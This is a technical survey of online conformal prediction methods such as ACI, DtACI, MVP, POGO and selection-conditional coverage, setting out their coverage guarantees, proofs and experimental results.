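
### The update and its guarantee

At step t, ACI replaces the target miss rate α with a working rate αₜ. The threshold is the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores, often only the recent ones. When the outcome arrives, errₜ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not, and the next working rate is

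αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ is a small positive number, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. With this γ and α = 0.1, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The set contains every outcome if αₜ falls below 0 and is empty if αₜ rises above 1.

Twenty-two consecutive misses lower the working rate αₜ from 0.1 to 0.001. A 23rd takes it below zero, and the set then contains every outcome, so a 24th is impossible.

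For every possible sequence of data, the miss rate over the first T steps satisfies

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The proof takes three steps.

1. The working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It moves by less than γ at a time. Once it is below 0, the next set cannot miss, so the rate rises, and once it is above 1, the next set must miss, so the rate falls.
2. Adding up the first T updates gives αT₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), where αT in the bracket is α times T.
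3. By step 1, the left side lies between −(α₁ + γ) and 1 − α₁ + γ. Dividing by γT gives the bound.

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, which is 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. The first figure exceeds the target miss rate of 0.1, but step 3 limits excess misses more tightly. There can be at most 21 more misses than the target number, and at most 181 fewer. After 1,000 steps, ACI has missed at most 121 times and may not have missed at all. After 10,000 steps, it has missed between 819 and 1,021 times.

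### What the 90% now refers to

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) guarantees 90% coverage in the long run, meaning that about 90% of the sets in one realised sequence contain their outcomes. The proof involves no probabilities, so it cannot imply that any particular set has a 90% chance of containing its outcome.

The guarantee also allows misses to bunch together. Suppose a quiet period produces 1,800 hits in a row, and the working rate climbs from 0.1 to 1. If conditions then change abruptly, 223 consecutive misses can follow before the set contains every possible outcome. The miss rate over all 2,023 steps is 11%, close to the target, but a user who started relying on the sets when conditions changed would have seen only misses.

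*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the gap of averages from the average of gaps. Suppose the target is 90% and the probability of coverage alternates between 80% and 100%. Average coverage is then 90%, so the gap of averages is zero, but each step is ten percentage points off target, so the average of gaps is ten points. A small average of gaps guarantees a small gap of averages, but not the reverse.

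DriftOCP aims to keep the average gap small. It holds the threshold fixed for a round, recalibrates on that round's scores, and makes each round three times as long as the last. Whenever the number of misses in any window ending at the current step is too far from the target, it starts again with short rounds. For independent data whose distribution changes abruptly N times, the sum of the gaps over T steps is of order √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. No rule that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on that rate.

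The theorem's constants are too conservative to use directly. At a 90% target, the alarm could not go off in the first 9,840 steps even if every set missed, although the scheduled recalibrations would still respond to the misses. The theorem also requires independence, which ACI's guarantee does not.

### The first experiments

In 2021, Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock volatility, measured as the square of each day's return. They made forecasts with GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which volatile days tend to follow volatile days, and refitted it daily on the last 1,250 trading days. The score was the forecast error divided by the forecast. They compared ACI with an otherwise identical method that kept the working rate at 0.1, and computed the coverage of each over moving windows of 500 days.

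ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected if each prediction set independently had a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The fixed method's coverage strayed far from 90%, and its sets failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Its five-year calibration window was evidently too slow to respond. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks but showed only four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the size of the contrast is not typical. They report that ACI performed well on all 12.

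However, a 500-day average is a lenient test for ACI. If the working rate is 0.1 at the start of a window, the update rule alone limits excess misses to 21, so coverage over the window cannot fall below 85.8%, even if the forecasts are very poor. The test shows that ACI corrected its errors within two years of trading, but not whether coverage was close to 90% on a given day or in a given week.

ACI's coverage fluctuated much more when the score was the plain forecast error than when that error was divided by the forecast, because large errors in volatile periods kept changing the threshold ACI needed.

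Their second experiment used county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results arrive. The fixed method's coverage dropped at each change of time zone, while ACI's stayed near 90% over windows of 300 counties.

### Choosing the step size

A larger γ corrects errors faster but makes the working rate less stable. Suppose the scores are independent and ACI knows their true quantiles, so that the ideal working rate is 0.1. The working rate then fluctuates around 0.1 with standard deviation √(γα(1 − α)/2), which is 1.5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 4.7 for γ = 0.05. ACI takes about 138 steps to halve an initial error in the working rate with the smaller γ, and about 14 with the larger.

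In the two-state series described earlier, turbulent spells last 20 steps on average, and a fixed threshold covers 66% of outcomes during them. With γ = 0.005, a spell of that length lowers the working rate from 0.1 to about 0.076, which raises coverage only to about 72% by the time the spell ends. Coverage of 90% would require a working rate of about 0.025. With γ = 0.05, two misses are enough to push the rate below 0.025, but chance misses in calm periods would lower it just as much.

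Gibbs and Candès derived a recommendation for γ when a hidden state that changes over time drives the data. Their bound on the squared coverage error is smallest when γ = √(2d), where d is the average change per step in the ideal working rate. The value 0.005 corresponds to d = 0.0000125. Users rarely know d, and it may change over time.

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) proposed DtACI, which chooses the step size γ from the data. It runs several copies of ACI with different values of γ and scores each with the pinball loss. ACI is a form of gradient descent on this loss, moving the working rate slightly in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. At each step, DtACI picks one copy at random, with higher probability for those with low recent losses. It also keeps a minimum weight on every copy, so that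 one suited to rapid change can quickly become the likely choice. An earlier method, AgACI, weights old and recent losses about equally, which works well when the pace of change is steady but can make it slow to react to a sudden shift.

The same paper addresses Bastani and colleagues' criticism that ACI might reach the right average coverage by alternating between sets that are too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès give evidence that DtACI did not do this on their data, but its long-run guarantee does not rule it out.

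In a larger comparison, *Report the Floor* (2026) tested 19 methods on 2,217 real series against a simple baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the last and puts a conformal interval around it. ACI and AgACI were among five methods that beat the baseline on 56% to 76% of the series by Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses. The baseline had better coverage, but its intervals were 13% to 36% wider than those of the adaptive methods that beat it. ACI and AgACI therefore scored better because their intervals were narrower.

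### Letting the step size shrink

Later work often applies the same correction to the threshold itself. If qₜ is the threshold and ηₜ the step size, the update is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + ηₜ(errₜ − α).

With a constant step size, the threshold under this rule never converges, even on independent data with an unchanging model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, proved that the current set's coverage will reach both 0% and 100% infinitely often. This happens because a long enough run of unlucky scores is certain to occur eventually, and each miss in it raises the threshold by the same amount.

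An event that happens infinitely often can still be rare. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the target is 90%, the step size is 0.05 and the threshold is at its ideal value of 0.9. Three misses in a row would raise the threshold above 1, making the set contain every outcome, but the probability of this is about 1 in 18,000. The probability that an unbroken run of hits would lower the threshold to zero is about 10⁻⁸⁵. The practical problem is therefore the threshold's swings between these extremes.

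If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold converges to the ideal one on independent data, and the coverage of each new set converges to 90%. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the threshold can travel any distance, while their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Steps of t^(−0.6) satisfy both conditions. For steps that never increase and scores between 0 and B, the long-run error on any sequence is still at most

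(B + η₁)/(η_T T).

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a constant step size. With B = 1, the bound after 10,000 time steps is 5 percentage points for a step size of t^(−0.6) and 0.2 percentage points for a constant step size of 0.05.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared constant and shrinking step sizes on Australian electricity demand, which drifts, and on shuffled ImageNet photographs, which do not. Each threshold's coverage, estimated on held-out data, stayed near 90% with shrinking steps and oscillated with constant ones. Yet over moving windows of 1,000 predictions, the share of sets that contained the true value varied less with constant steps. Even a threshold fixed at its ideal value produces runs of misses by chance, and the constant-step method compensated for them by making the next sets too wide. A share that stays unusually close to 90% can therefore be a sign of overcorrection.

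Small step sizes slow the correction when the distribution changes late. At time 10,000, a step size of t^(−0.6) is about 0.004, so raising the threshold by 0.5 takes about 140 misses, compared with 12 for a constant step size of 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their bound to step sizes that increase again when the data seem to have shifted, provided the increases are rare enough.

### Recomputing old errors

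ACI changes which quantile of the past scores it uses, but usually doesn't change the scores. After a shift, many of these scores come from predictions made before the model was updated on the new data. These errors may be much larger than the updated model's, and they keep the intervals wide long after the model has adapted.

In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Jun and Ohn recompute every error in a recent window whenever a new outcome arrives. Each recomputed error is the one the current model would make on a past case if that case were left out of its training data. Refitting the model for every case would be too slow, so they use kernel ridge regression, a flexible method whose leave-one-out errors can be calculated without refitting. The leave-one-out error for case i equals its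 ordinary error divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ, where Sᵢᵢ measures how strongly the case influences its own prediction. This reduces the computation per step from the fourth power of the window size to its square.

In one simulation, the coefficients of a linear model changed after 250 steps. With a 90% target, ordinary ACI covered 95.5% of outcomes with intervals 4.13 wide on average. Retrospective adjustment with the same type of model covered 90.5% with intervals 2.89 wide, 30% narrower. In a second, nonlinear simulation, its intervals were 19% narrower.

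Some of the narrowing comes from lower coverage rather than better predictions. For normal errors with constant spread, lowering coverage from 95.5% to 90.5% would by itself narrow the intervals by 17%. The higher coverage is consistent with ACI's guarantee, which bounds overcoverage much more loosely than undercoverage.

On three real datasets, including the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, the adjusted method's coverage stayed nearly constant, while that of the unadjusted methods dropped sharply after shifts. The adjusted method leaves ACI's update unchanged, so it keeps ACI's long-run guarantee but adds no guarantee for single steps. It works only for models with a suitable leave-one-out formula, and the user must choose the window size in advance.

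### The cost of a tighter long-run guarantee

Constant step sizes keep long-run average coverage close to its target, but they also keep moving the threshold when the data distribution has not changed. Shrinking the steps over time reduces this movement but weakens control of the average. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) worked out how much of this trade-off is unavoidable.

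Let E_T be the number of misses in the first T steps minus the target number αT. They require that on every sequence and at every T,

|E_T|/T ≤ κT^(−β),

where κ is a constant of at least 1/2 and β is between 0 and 1. A larger β forces the miss rate towards its target faster. ACI with a constant step satisfies the condition with β = 1, since its excess stays below a fixed number for ever.

They then ask how much this requirement worsens performance when the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution. They compare the method with an oracle, which knows the distribution and whose sets have exactly a 1 − α chance of coverage at every step. The measure is the expected number of steps at which one covers the outcome and the other misses it. When both use thresholds on the same score, this number equals the sum of the gaps between the method's coverage probability and 1 − α, which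 is the quantity Liang and colleagues study.

Some cost is inevitable because a real method has to learn the threshold. After t observations, the calibration-conditional coverage of split conformal prediction is typically off by an amount of order 1/√t, and these errors add up to order √T. No method can do better in rate over all the distributions considered. Gui and colleagues prove that with the long-run requirement, the lowest achievable cost is of order

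T^max(1/2, β).

For β up to 1/2, the requirement does not change the rate. Above 1/2, the cost grows as T^β.

The change comes at β = 1/2 because, above that value, the allowed excess of κT^(1−β) grows more slowly than the random variation in a perfect predictor's misses. This predictor, the oracle, misses each outcome independently with probability α, so its excess E_T has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T), or 0.3√T at a 90% target. The table compares this standard deviation with the allowed excess for κ = 0.5.

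| | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's standard deviation | 30 | 300 |
| Excess allowed, β = 0.3 | 315 | 7,924 |
| Excess allowed, β = 0.5 | 50 | 500 |
| Excess allowed, β = 0.7 | 7.9 | 31.5 |

With β = 0.3, the limit is more than ten standard deviations away after 10,000 steps and gets further away over time. The oracle would almost never reach it, so enforcing it does almost no harm. With β = 0.7, the oracle would repeatedly exceed the limit by chance. A method that stays within it must cover some outcomes that the oracle misses, and miss some that the oracle covers, to keep the count within the limit.

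To show that this costs at least order T^β, Gui and colleagues divide the T steps into blocks of n steps.

1. Within a block, the oracle's excess typically changes by an amount of order √n.
2. The constrained method's excess can change by at most 2κT^(1−β), because it has to stay within the limits at both ends of the block.
3. They choose n proportional to T^(2−2β), with a constant large enough that the oracle's expected change is at least twice what the constrained method can manage. The two must then disagree at a number of steps of order √n in each block.
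4. There are about T/n blocks, so the total is of order T/√n, which is T^β.

The argument does not depend on learning, so even a method that knows the distribution exactly incurs this penalty, which is proportional to T when β = 1. With κ = 0.5 and a 90% target, that requirement determines whether to hit or miss at nine steps out of ten, so the data have almost no influence.

### Truncated split conformal prediction

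A simple method achieves the optimal rate. It runs split conformal prediction on all past scores and intervenes only when the next outcome could break the limit:

1. If a miss would push the excess above κt^(1−β), output the set of all outcomes.
2. If a hit would push the excess below −κt^(1−β), output the empty set.
3. Otherwise, output the ordinary split conformal set.

The underlying method keeps learning from every observation, including at steps where the rule replaced its set. If β is below 1/2 and the data are independent, the expected number of interventions is bounded regardless of the sequence's length.

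ACI with shrinking steps can meet the same requirement, but at a higher cost. With a fixed score whose density is bounded above and away from zero, steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)) give a cost of order T^((1+β)/2). At β = 0.5, this is T^0.75, compared with T^0.5 for the truncated method. ACI moves its threshold after every observation, while the truncated method changes the conformal threshold only when necessary.

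Gui and colleagues simulated both methods on independent data, with 500 runs of 250,000 steps each and a 90% target. The outcome was a sine curve plus noise whose spread grew with the input. The score, the error divided by that spread, was uniform between 0 and 1. Both methods had the same long-run guarantee, with κ = 2, and ACI started at the ideal threshold. ACI accumulated disagreements faster at all three values of β tested, and the totals grew at about the theoretical rates.

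Normal approximations give a rough idea of the totals in this set-up after 250,000 steps.

| β | ACI with shrinking steps | Truncated split conformal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 840 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 240 |
| 0.7 | 7,700 | 430 |

At β = 0.7, ACI's coverage probability is off by about three percentage points on average over the run, while the truncated method's is off by less than 0.2 points. At β = 0.3, both are off by less than 0.4 points on average, so the difference in rates matters little for a run of this length.

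The comparison assumes that the distribution of scores stays fixed, but ACI is designed for cases where it changes. Suppose that after 10,000 stable steps all new scores are larger than any old one. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the truncated method could miss about 55 times in a row before reaching its limit. Its conformal threshold would remain in the old range until new scores made up a tenth of the record, which takes 1,111 steps. For most of that time, it would output the set of all outcomes on about nine steps in ten and miss on the others. Its long-run coverage would meet the requirement, but the sets would be useless. ACI with a constant step size would move its threshold to the new range much sooner.

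The truncation rule works with any underlying method, so a user could apply it to one that recalibrates on recent data. On independent data, the loss is then at most twice that of the underlying method, plus the loss from enforcing the limit. No matching result yet covers drifting data, and Gui and colleagues list keeping the sets informative under drift as an open problem. Their measure of loss also ignores the size of the sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) accounts for interval length and proves that no single algorithm can achieve the best possible guarantees for both arbitrary and exchangeable sequences.

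## Online guarantees for groups, thresholds and time windows

Guarantees like that of ACI limit only the total number of misses. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) objects that a trivial strategy can meet a 90% long-run target by outputting every possible outcome on 90% of steps and nothing on the rest, although these sets carry no information about the outcomes.

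The remedy is to measure coverage separately at each threshold level. A method is threshold-calibrated if its coverage is close to 90% at every level it uses. The trivial strategy fails this test because, if scores run from 0 to 1, it has 100% coverage when it uses the highest threshold and 0% when it outputs the empty set. Multivalid coverage extends the requirement to groups, which may overlap. For every pair of a group and a level, coverage must be close to 90% over the steps at which the case belonged to the group and the threshold fell in the level.

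### The MVP algorithm

MVP, short for MultiValid Predictor, divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal threshold levels (40 in the experiments). For each pair of a group and a level, it records the number of steps n at which the pair occurred and the excess V, which is the number of hits minus 90% of n. Each step goes as follows:

1. Find the groups that contain the new case.
2. For each level i, add up (e^(ηV/f(n)) − e^(−ηV/f(n)))/f(n) over those groups. Here η is a small constant and f(n) is √n times a logarithmic factor. The sum Cᵢ is positive if the level has, on balance, covered too often in these groups, and negative if it has covered too rarely.
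3. If every Cᵢ is positive, use the threshold 0. If every Cᵢ is negative, use 1.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring levels whose sums have opposite signs. Use a threshold either just below their shared boundary or exactly on it, choosing the lower level with probability |Cᵢ₊₁|/(|Cᵢ| + |Cᵢ₊₁|).
5. Observe the outcome and update n and V for the pairs that occurred.

The two thresholds in step 4 are so close together that the result, a hit or a miss, will almost certainly be the same whichever one the algorithm picks. The random choice only determines which level's record the result goes into. If Cᵢ is 3 and Cᵢ₊₁ is −1, the result goes to the lower level a quarter of the time, and ¼ × 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 0. To a first approximation, neither a hit nor a miss then increases the overall error on average, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing the outcomes.

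The argument fails if many scores share the same value, because a tiny change in the threshold could then turn a miss into a hit. Bastani and colleagues therefore assume that a score is unlikely to fall in any given very short interval. Adding a little random noise to the scores ensures this.

### What an error of 1/√n means

For a pair seen n times, MVP's expected coverage error is of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, that is about 14 percentage points for a pair seen 50 times and 1.4 points for one seen 5,000 times. With 20 groups and 40 levels, the theorem's constant is above 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing at either count. Bastani and colleagues believe that the constant grows with the number of pairs because of their proof, not the algorithm.

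They also argue that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate, because even an oracle's number of hits in n steps varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3√n. As a share of the steps, this is 4.2 percentage points for 50 steps and 0.4 points for 5,000.

ACI keeps its overall count closer to the target than this by widening its sets after chance misses. Gui and colleagues showed that this widening makes coverage at individual steps less accurate. Threshold calibration prevents wider sets at one level from making up for misses at another, because each set counts only towards its own level.

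### The 2022 experiments

Bastani and colleagues compared MVP with split conformal prediction on synthetic data with 20 overlapping groups, one much noisier than the rest. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered too little in the noisy group. The largest-threshold rule covered too much in every other group. MVP was on target in all 20 groups, with narrower intervals than the largest-threshold rule. On 30,000 ImageNet photographs, where the data were exchangeable and only overall coverage mattered, MVP had little room to improve on standard methods. Its sets contained the true label 90.2% of the time and averaged 2.14 labels, compared with 90.5% and 2.05 labels for a standard conformal method.

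The comparison with ACI used 5,283 days of share prices for the chip maker AMD. Overall coverage was close to 90% for both methods, and slightly closer for ACI. Bastani and colleagues then defined 20 groups, one for each whole number from 1 to 20, containing the days whose number was divisible by it. They added noise to a day's returns for each group the day belonged to. MVP's coverage stayed near 90% in every group, while ACI's fell 10 to 20 percentage points short in many groups.

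In a final test, the scores rose steadily from 0 to 0.5, so each was larger than all earlier ones. Both methods kept their long-run coverage near 90%, but the average interval width was 0.526 for MVP and 1.839 for ACI, out of a maximum of 2. The narrowest intervals that covered every outcome would have averaged 0.5. Using the full width on nine steps in ten and just missing on the tenth gives an average of about 1.85, close to ACI's, so ACI had in effect become this trivial strategy.

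This failure comes from the version of ACI they tested, which sets its threshold to a quantile of past scores. When every new score exceeds all the old ones, any such quantile is too low, and only the set of all outcomes is sure to contain the new one. The version that adjusts the threshold directly would have followed the scores. With a step size of 0.05, its intervals would have had an average width of about 0.54, nearly as narrow as MVP's.

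MVP's own weakness is that it never discounts old records. In simulations by Gibbs and Candès, it worked well when the distribution stayed fixed but adapted poorly to both gradual and sudden shifts. On share prices, it often behaved almost like a method that never adjusted its working rate. Gibbs and Candès also sorted the days by working rate and found that DtACI's coverage was very close to 90% in most bins. This is evidence that DtACI does not merely alternate between sets that are too large and too small, because alternation would have given too much coverage at low rates and too little at high ones.

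### When low regret implies coverage

Many online methods also have a guarantee on regret, which compares their losses with those of some alternative. The usual loss is the pinball loss. At a 90% target, it is 0.9 for each unit the threshold is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. External regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that low external regret rules out the trivial strategy of using the threshold 1 on nine steps in ten and 0 on the tenth. If every score is 0.5, this strategy has an average loss of 0.09 per step, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 has no loss, so the strategy's regret grows in proportion to time.

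Low external regret doesn't imply good coverage. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives a counterexample, adapted here to a 90% target with slightly different numbers. Suppose the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the method's thresholds alternate between 0.49 and 0.99. Every set misses, but only by 0.01, so the loss is 0.009 per step. The best fixed threshold is 1, which always covers but loses 0.025 per step on average because it is too high half the time. The method therefore has negative regret and zero coverage.

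The counterexample depends on thresholds that anticipate the scores. If the scores are independent draws from one sufficiently smooth distribution, and the method chooses its threshold without seeing the input, the thresholds cannot anticipate the scores and low regret implies coverage. If the method sees the input first, it can have low regret without coverage even when the draws are independent. This can happen with just two types of patient, one always scoring 0.5 and the other always scoring 1.

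Swap regret, a fairer comparison, measures how much the method could have reduced its loss by replacing each threshold value with a better one every time it used that value. In the example, replacing 0.49 with 0.5 and 0.99 with 1 would remove the whole loss, so the swap regret is large. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth scores, vanishing average swap regret and threshold-calibrated coverage imply each other.

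| Type of regret kept low | Conditions | Coverage that follows |
|---|---|---|
| External | Independent draws, threshold chosen without the input | Long-run |
| External | Independent draws, threshold depends on the input | None |
| External | Arbitrary sequence | None |
| External, within each group | Threshold depends on the group | None |
| Swap | Smooth scores at each threshold value | Long-run at each threshold value |
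| Swap, within each group | Smooth scores for each pair of group and value | Long-run for each pair |

### Groups without threshold calibration

Group-conditional ACI (GCACI), the version of ACI for groups that Ramalingam and colleagues analyse, sets its threshold for each case by summing one number for each group that contains the case. After a miss, it raises each of these numbers by 0.9η, where η is the step size, and after a hit it lowers them by 0.1η. If the numbers start at zero, a group's number always equals η times its excess misses (its misses minus 10% of its cases). A limit on the size of the numbers therefore limits the coverage error in every group. GCACI's coverage guarantee comes from this limit rather than from its regret, and ACI's guarantee does not come from regret either.

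With a step size of 1, k groups and T steps, the bound on the error for a group seen n times is of order √(kT)/n. In the experiments, which included the noisy AMD data, the numbers stayed small and the error shrank much faster, roughly as 1/n. GCACI also reached the target faster than MVP, which did not fully converge for some of the smaller groups. These results don't contradict the 1/√n limit, because GCACI controls coverage in each group but not at each threshold level within it.

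The user still has to choose the step size. A larger one brought coverage to the target faster, but the regret guarantee becomes vacuous for any constant step size. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) removes this choice with a method called POGO. For each group, POGO keeps an imaginary sum of money and bets part of it on a miss or a hit at the next step. The size of the bet sets the group's contribution to the threshold. A long run of misses multiplies the money, so the threshold rises faster and faster until it exceeds the scores.

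The table shows both bounds after 10,000 steps, with 20 groups, scores between 0 and 1, a 90% target and a step size of 1 for GCACI.

| Times the group appeared | Largest coverage error, GCACI | Largest coverage error, POGO |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No limit | 60 points |
| 500 | 85 points | 11 points |
| 5,000 | 8.5 points | 2.8 points |

POGO's advantage on real data was smaller than these bounds suggest. On hospital stays and share prices, its intervals were slightly narrower than GCACI's, but its coverage was one to two percentage points too low.

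### Guarantees over time windows

Coverage can also be conditioned on a time window. A method with 90% coverage over ten years may have had much lower coverage in the last month, and defining groups helps only if the user can tell in advance when coverage will drop.

DtACI, which combines copies of ACI with different step sizes, has a guarantee for every window of a length w that the user chooses. It compares the method with the ideal working rates, those that would give exactly 90% coverage at each step. The average pinball loss over the window exceeds that of the ideal rates by at most an amount of order

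√(ln w/w) + √(M/w),

where M is the total distance the ideal rate moves during the window. If conditions barely change, a long window makes both terms small.

This bound is on loss, and Gibbs and Candès need two assumptions to get from it to a bound on coverage error. First, given the past, the working rate that would only just have covered the outcome must have a probability density that is nowhere close to zero, so that a small excess loss means the working rate is close to the ideal one. Second, the chance of coverage must change smoothly with the working rate, so that a nearly ideal rate gives nearly 90% coverage. Even then, the bound limits only the average squared error over the window, and single steps can be further off.

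The constants in the bound are also large. With no drift at all and the most favourable density, the bound on the typical error falls below five percentage points only for windows of more than 100 million steps. In practice DtACI did far better than the bound guarantees. On four stocks, its coverage over 500-day windows varied about as much as it would have if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

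Strongly adaptive methods cover all window lengths at once. Bhatnagar and colleagues' version, SAOCP, starts a new copy of an online method at every step and gives each copy a limited lifetime. Most copies live briefly and a few live long, so at any moment some have seen only recent data. SAOCP averages their thresholds, giving more weight to those that have done well. If scores lie between 0 and D, its regret in every window of w steps, compared with the best fixed threshold for that window, is at most

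15D√(w(ln T + 1)).

The trivial strategy can have a regret of 0.09D per step, and this bound is lower only for windows of about 385,000 steps or more. For shorter windows, the evidence that SAOCP does better comes from experiments.

Coverage in every window again requires assumptions that the score distributions are regular and that their true quantiles move little within the window. In the most favourable case, where the quantiles do not move, the coverage error over a window of w steps is of order w^(−1/4). For 500 steps, this is about 21 percentage points before constants and logarithmic factors.

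Bhatnagar and colleagues tested SAOCP on 4,227 daily series from a forecasting competition, using Prophet as the forecasting model. Each series had 120 test steps. They measured how far coverage was from 90% in each series' worst 20-step window, then averaged that gap over all the series.

| Method | Average error in the worst 20-step window |
|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 61 points |
| DtACI, adjusting the quantile level | 40 points |
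| DtACI, adjusting the threshold itself | 21 points |
| SAOCP | 17 points |

Even if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of exactly 10%, chance alone would give a figure of roughly 13 points, so SAOCP left little room for improvement. Most of its advantage over standard DtACI came from adjusting the threshold directly, and the strongly adaptive design accounted for only the remaining four points.

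### Rare contexts, unnamed groups and sudden changes

Each added condition leaves fewer steps to learn from. A group that appears on 5% of 10,000 steps has 500 cases, and if they are spread evenly over MVP's 40 threshold levels, each combination of group and threshold has about 12. The 1/√n rate gives an error of around 28 percentage points, again ignoring constants. For groups that become rarer over time, POGO's bound still shrinks to zero if the number of cases grows faster than ln T, while GCACI's needs it to grow faster than √T. After a million steps, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. No method in this section guarantees useful coverage for a type of case that has appeared only once or twice.

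The guarantees also apply only to the groups the user names. Suppose a hospital names groups by age and by diagnosis, and elderly patients with one particular diagnosis make up a tenth of each group they belong to. Coverage can be 90% in all the named groups even if every prediction set for these patients misses the true outcome. The hospital can fix this by naming the combination as a group, but it has to suspect the problem first.

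Group guarantees cannot protect the first steps after an unexpected change, because no one can identify those steps in advance. Window guarantees don't fully protect them either, because a 500-step window with exactly 90% coverage can contain 50 misses in a row directly after the change. Requiring at least 90% coverage in every 20-step window would limit runs of misses to two, but even perfectly calibrated prediction sets would often fail that requirement by chance.

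Recovery is slowest when a change affects a rare group. Suppose the group's cases belong to no other group, their scores jump by 0.6, and GCACI uses a step size of 0.01. Each miss raises the threshold by 0.009, so rising by 0.6 takes about 67 misses, or about 1,300 steps if the group appears on one step in twenty. Bharti and colleagues simulated a jump of this size in a rare group, with cases that could belong to several of 50 groups. GCACI with this step size did well before the jump but had long runs of misses afterwards, while POGO's runs stayed short.

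## Coverage on the cases where the system acts

When a system uses its prediction sets to decide when to act, nobody can specify in advance which cases it will act on, because that depends on the sets. Suppose a diagnostic system acts alone when its set contains a single diagnosis and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor. It acts alone in 60% of cases, and its set contains the right diagnosis in 85% of them. In the other 40%, coverage is 97.5%. Overall coverage is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 97.5% = 90%, exactly on target, yet the system acts on a wrong diagnosis in 15% of the cases it handles alone. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have a set that omits the right diagnosis, and 90 of them are not referred to a doctor.

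Misses tend to collect in small prediction sets. With two possible diagnoses, a set containing both cannot miss, so every miss falls on a set with one member or none. If a system acts on a share p of cases, marginal coverage guarantees only that the miss rate among them is at most α/p, as it does for any subgroup of that size. At a 90% coverage target (α = 10%), that limit is 16.7% for p = 60%. For p = 10% it is 100%, so the prediction set could miss in every case where the system acts.

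*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data with a target miss rate of 1%. A laboratory would spend its money on the compounds whose prediction set contained only the label "active", but more than 30% of those sets were wrong.

### Recalibrating on the selected cases

Jin and Ren's remedy is selection-conditional coverage,

P(Y ∈ C(X), given that the rule selects the case) ≥ 1 − α.

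The ordinary threshold fails this test because a selected case is no longer exchangeable with the whole calibration set. Their method, JOMI, looks for the calibration cases that are still comparable with it:

1. Apply the selection rule to the new cases and take one that it selects.
2. For a candidate outcome y, swap this case with a calibration case. The calibration case now counts as new, and the selected case joins the calibration set with outcome y.
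3. Apply the rule again. If it selects the calibration case in its new position, add that case to the reference set.
4. After doing this for every calibration case, compute the conformal threshold from the reference set alone, and include y if its score does not exceed the threshold.

At the true outcome, the new case and the members of the reference set are interchangeable. Any of them could equally well have been the selected case, so the rank argument applies within this smaller pool. If scores have no ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most the average of 1/(1 + r), where r is the size of the reference set.

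The guarantee requires that the new case be exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the inputs of the other new cases, and that the rule not depend on the order of the calibration cases. The rule can otherwise be complicated. For example, it can use calibration outcomes, compare all the new cases with one another, or choose patients under a budget.

When a system selects only a small fraction of cases, few calibration points are available for computing the threshold. If a laboratory picks the ten compounds with the highest predicted activity out of 1,000, the reference set consists of the calibration compounds whose predicted activity is higher than that of every rejected compound. With 1,000 calibration compounds, the reference set has about ten members, which is barely enough for a finite threshold at a 90% coverage target.

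The selection must also be made before the final sets are computed, because using those sets to choose when to act is a second selection, which the guarantee does not cover. In the diagnostic example, JOMI could recalibrate the sets for the 600 patients in 1,000 whose first set had one member, which would lower the expected number of misses among them from 90 to about 60. The new sets are larger, and perhaps only 400 of them still have one member. If the system acts alone only on those 400, all 60 misses could fall among them, and 15% of its actions would again be based on a wrong diagnosis.

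Another common measure, the false coverage rate, can stay within its limit even when sets miss too often on the selected cases. It is the expected share of selected cases whose sets miss, counted as zero when the rule selects nothing. For one new case at a time, it equals the probability that the rule selects the case and the set misses. In the diagnostic example this is 0.6 × 15% = 9%, which satisfies a 10% limit even though the sets miss in 15% of selected cases.

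### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Many systems cannot defer and have to turn each set into an action. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study an agent who wants a level of utility that holds with high probability. For each input x, the agent chooses an action a(x) and states a floor ν(x) for its utility u, such that

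P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

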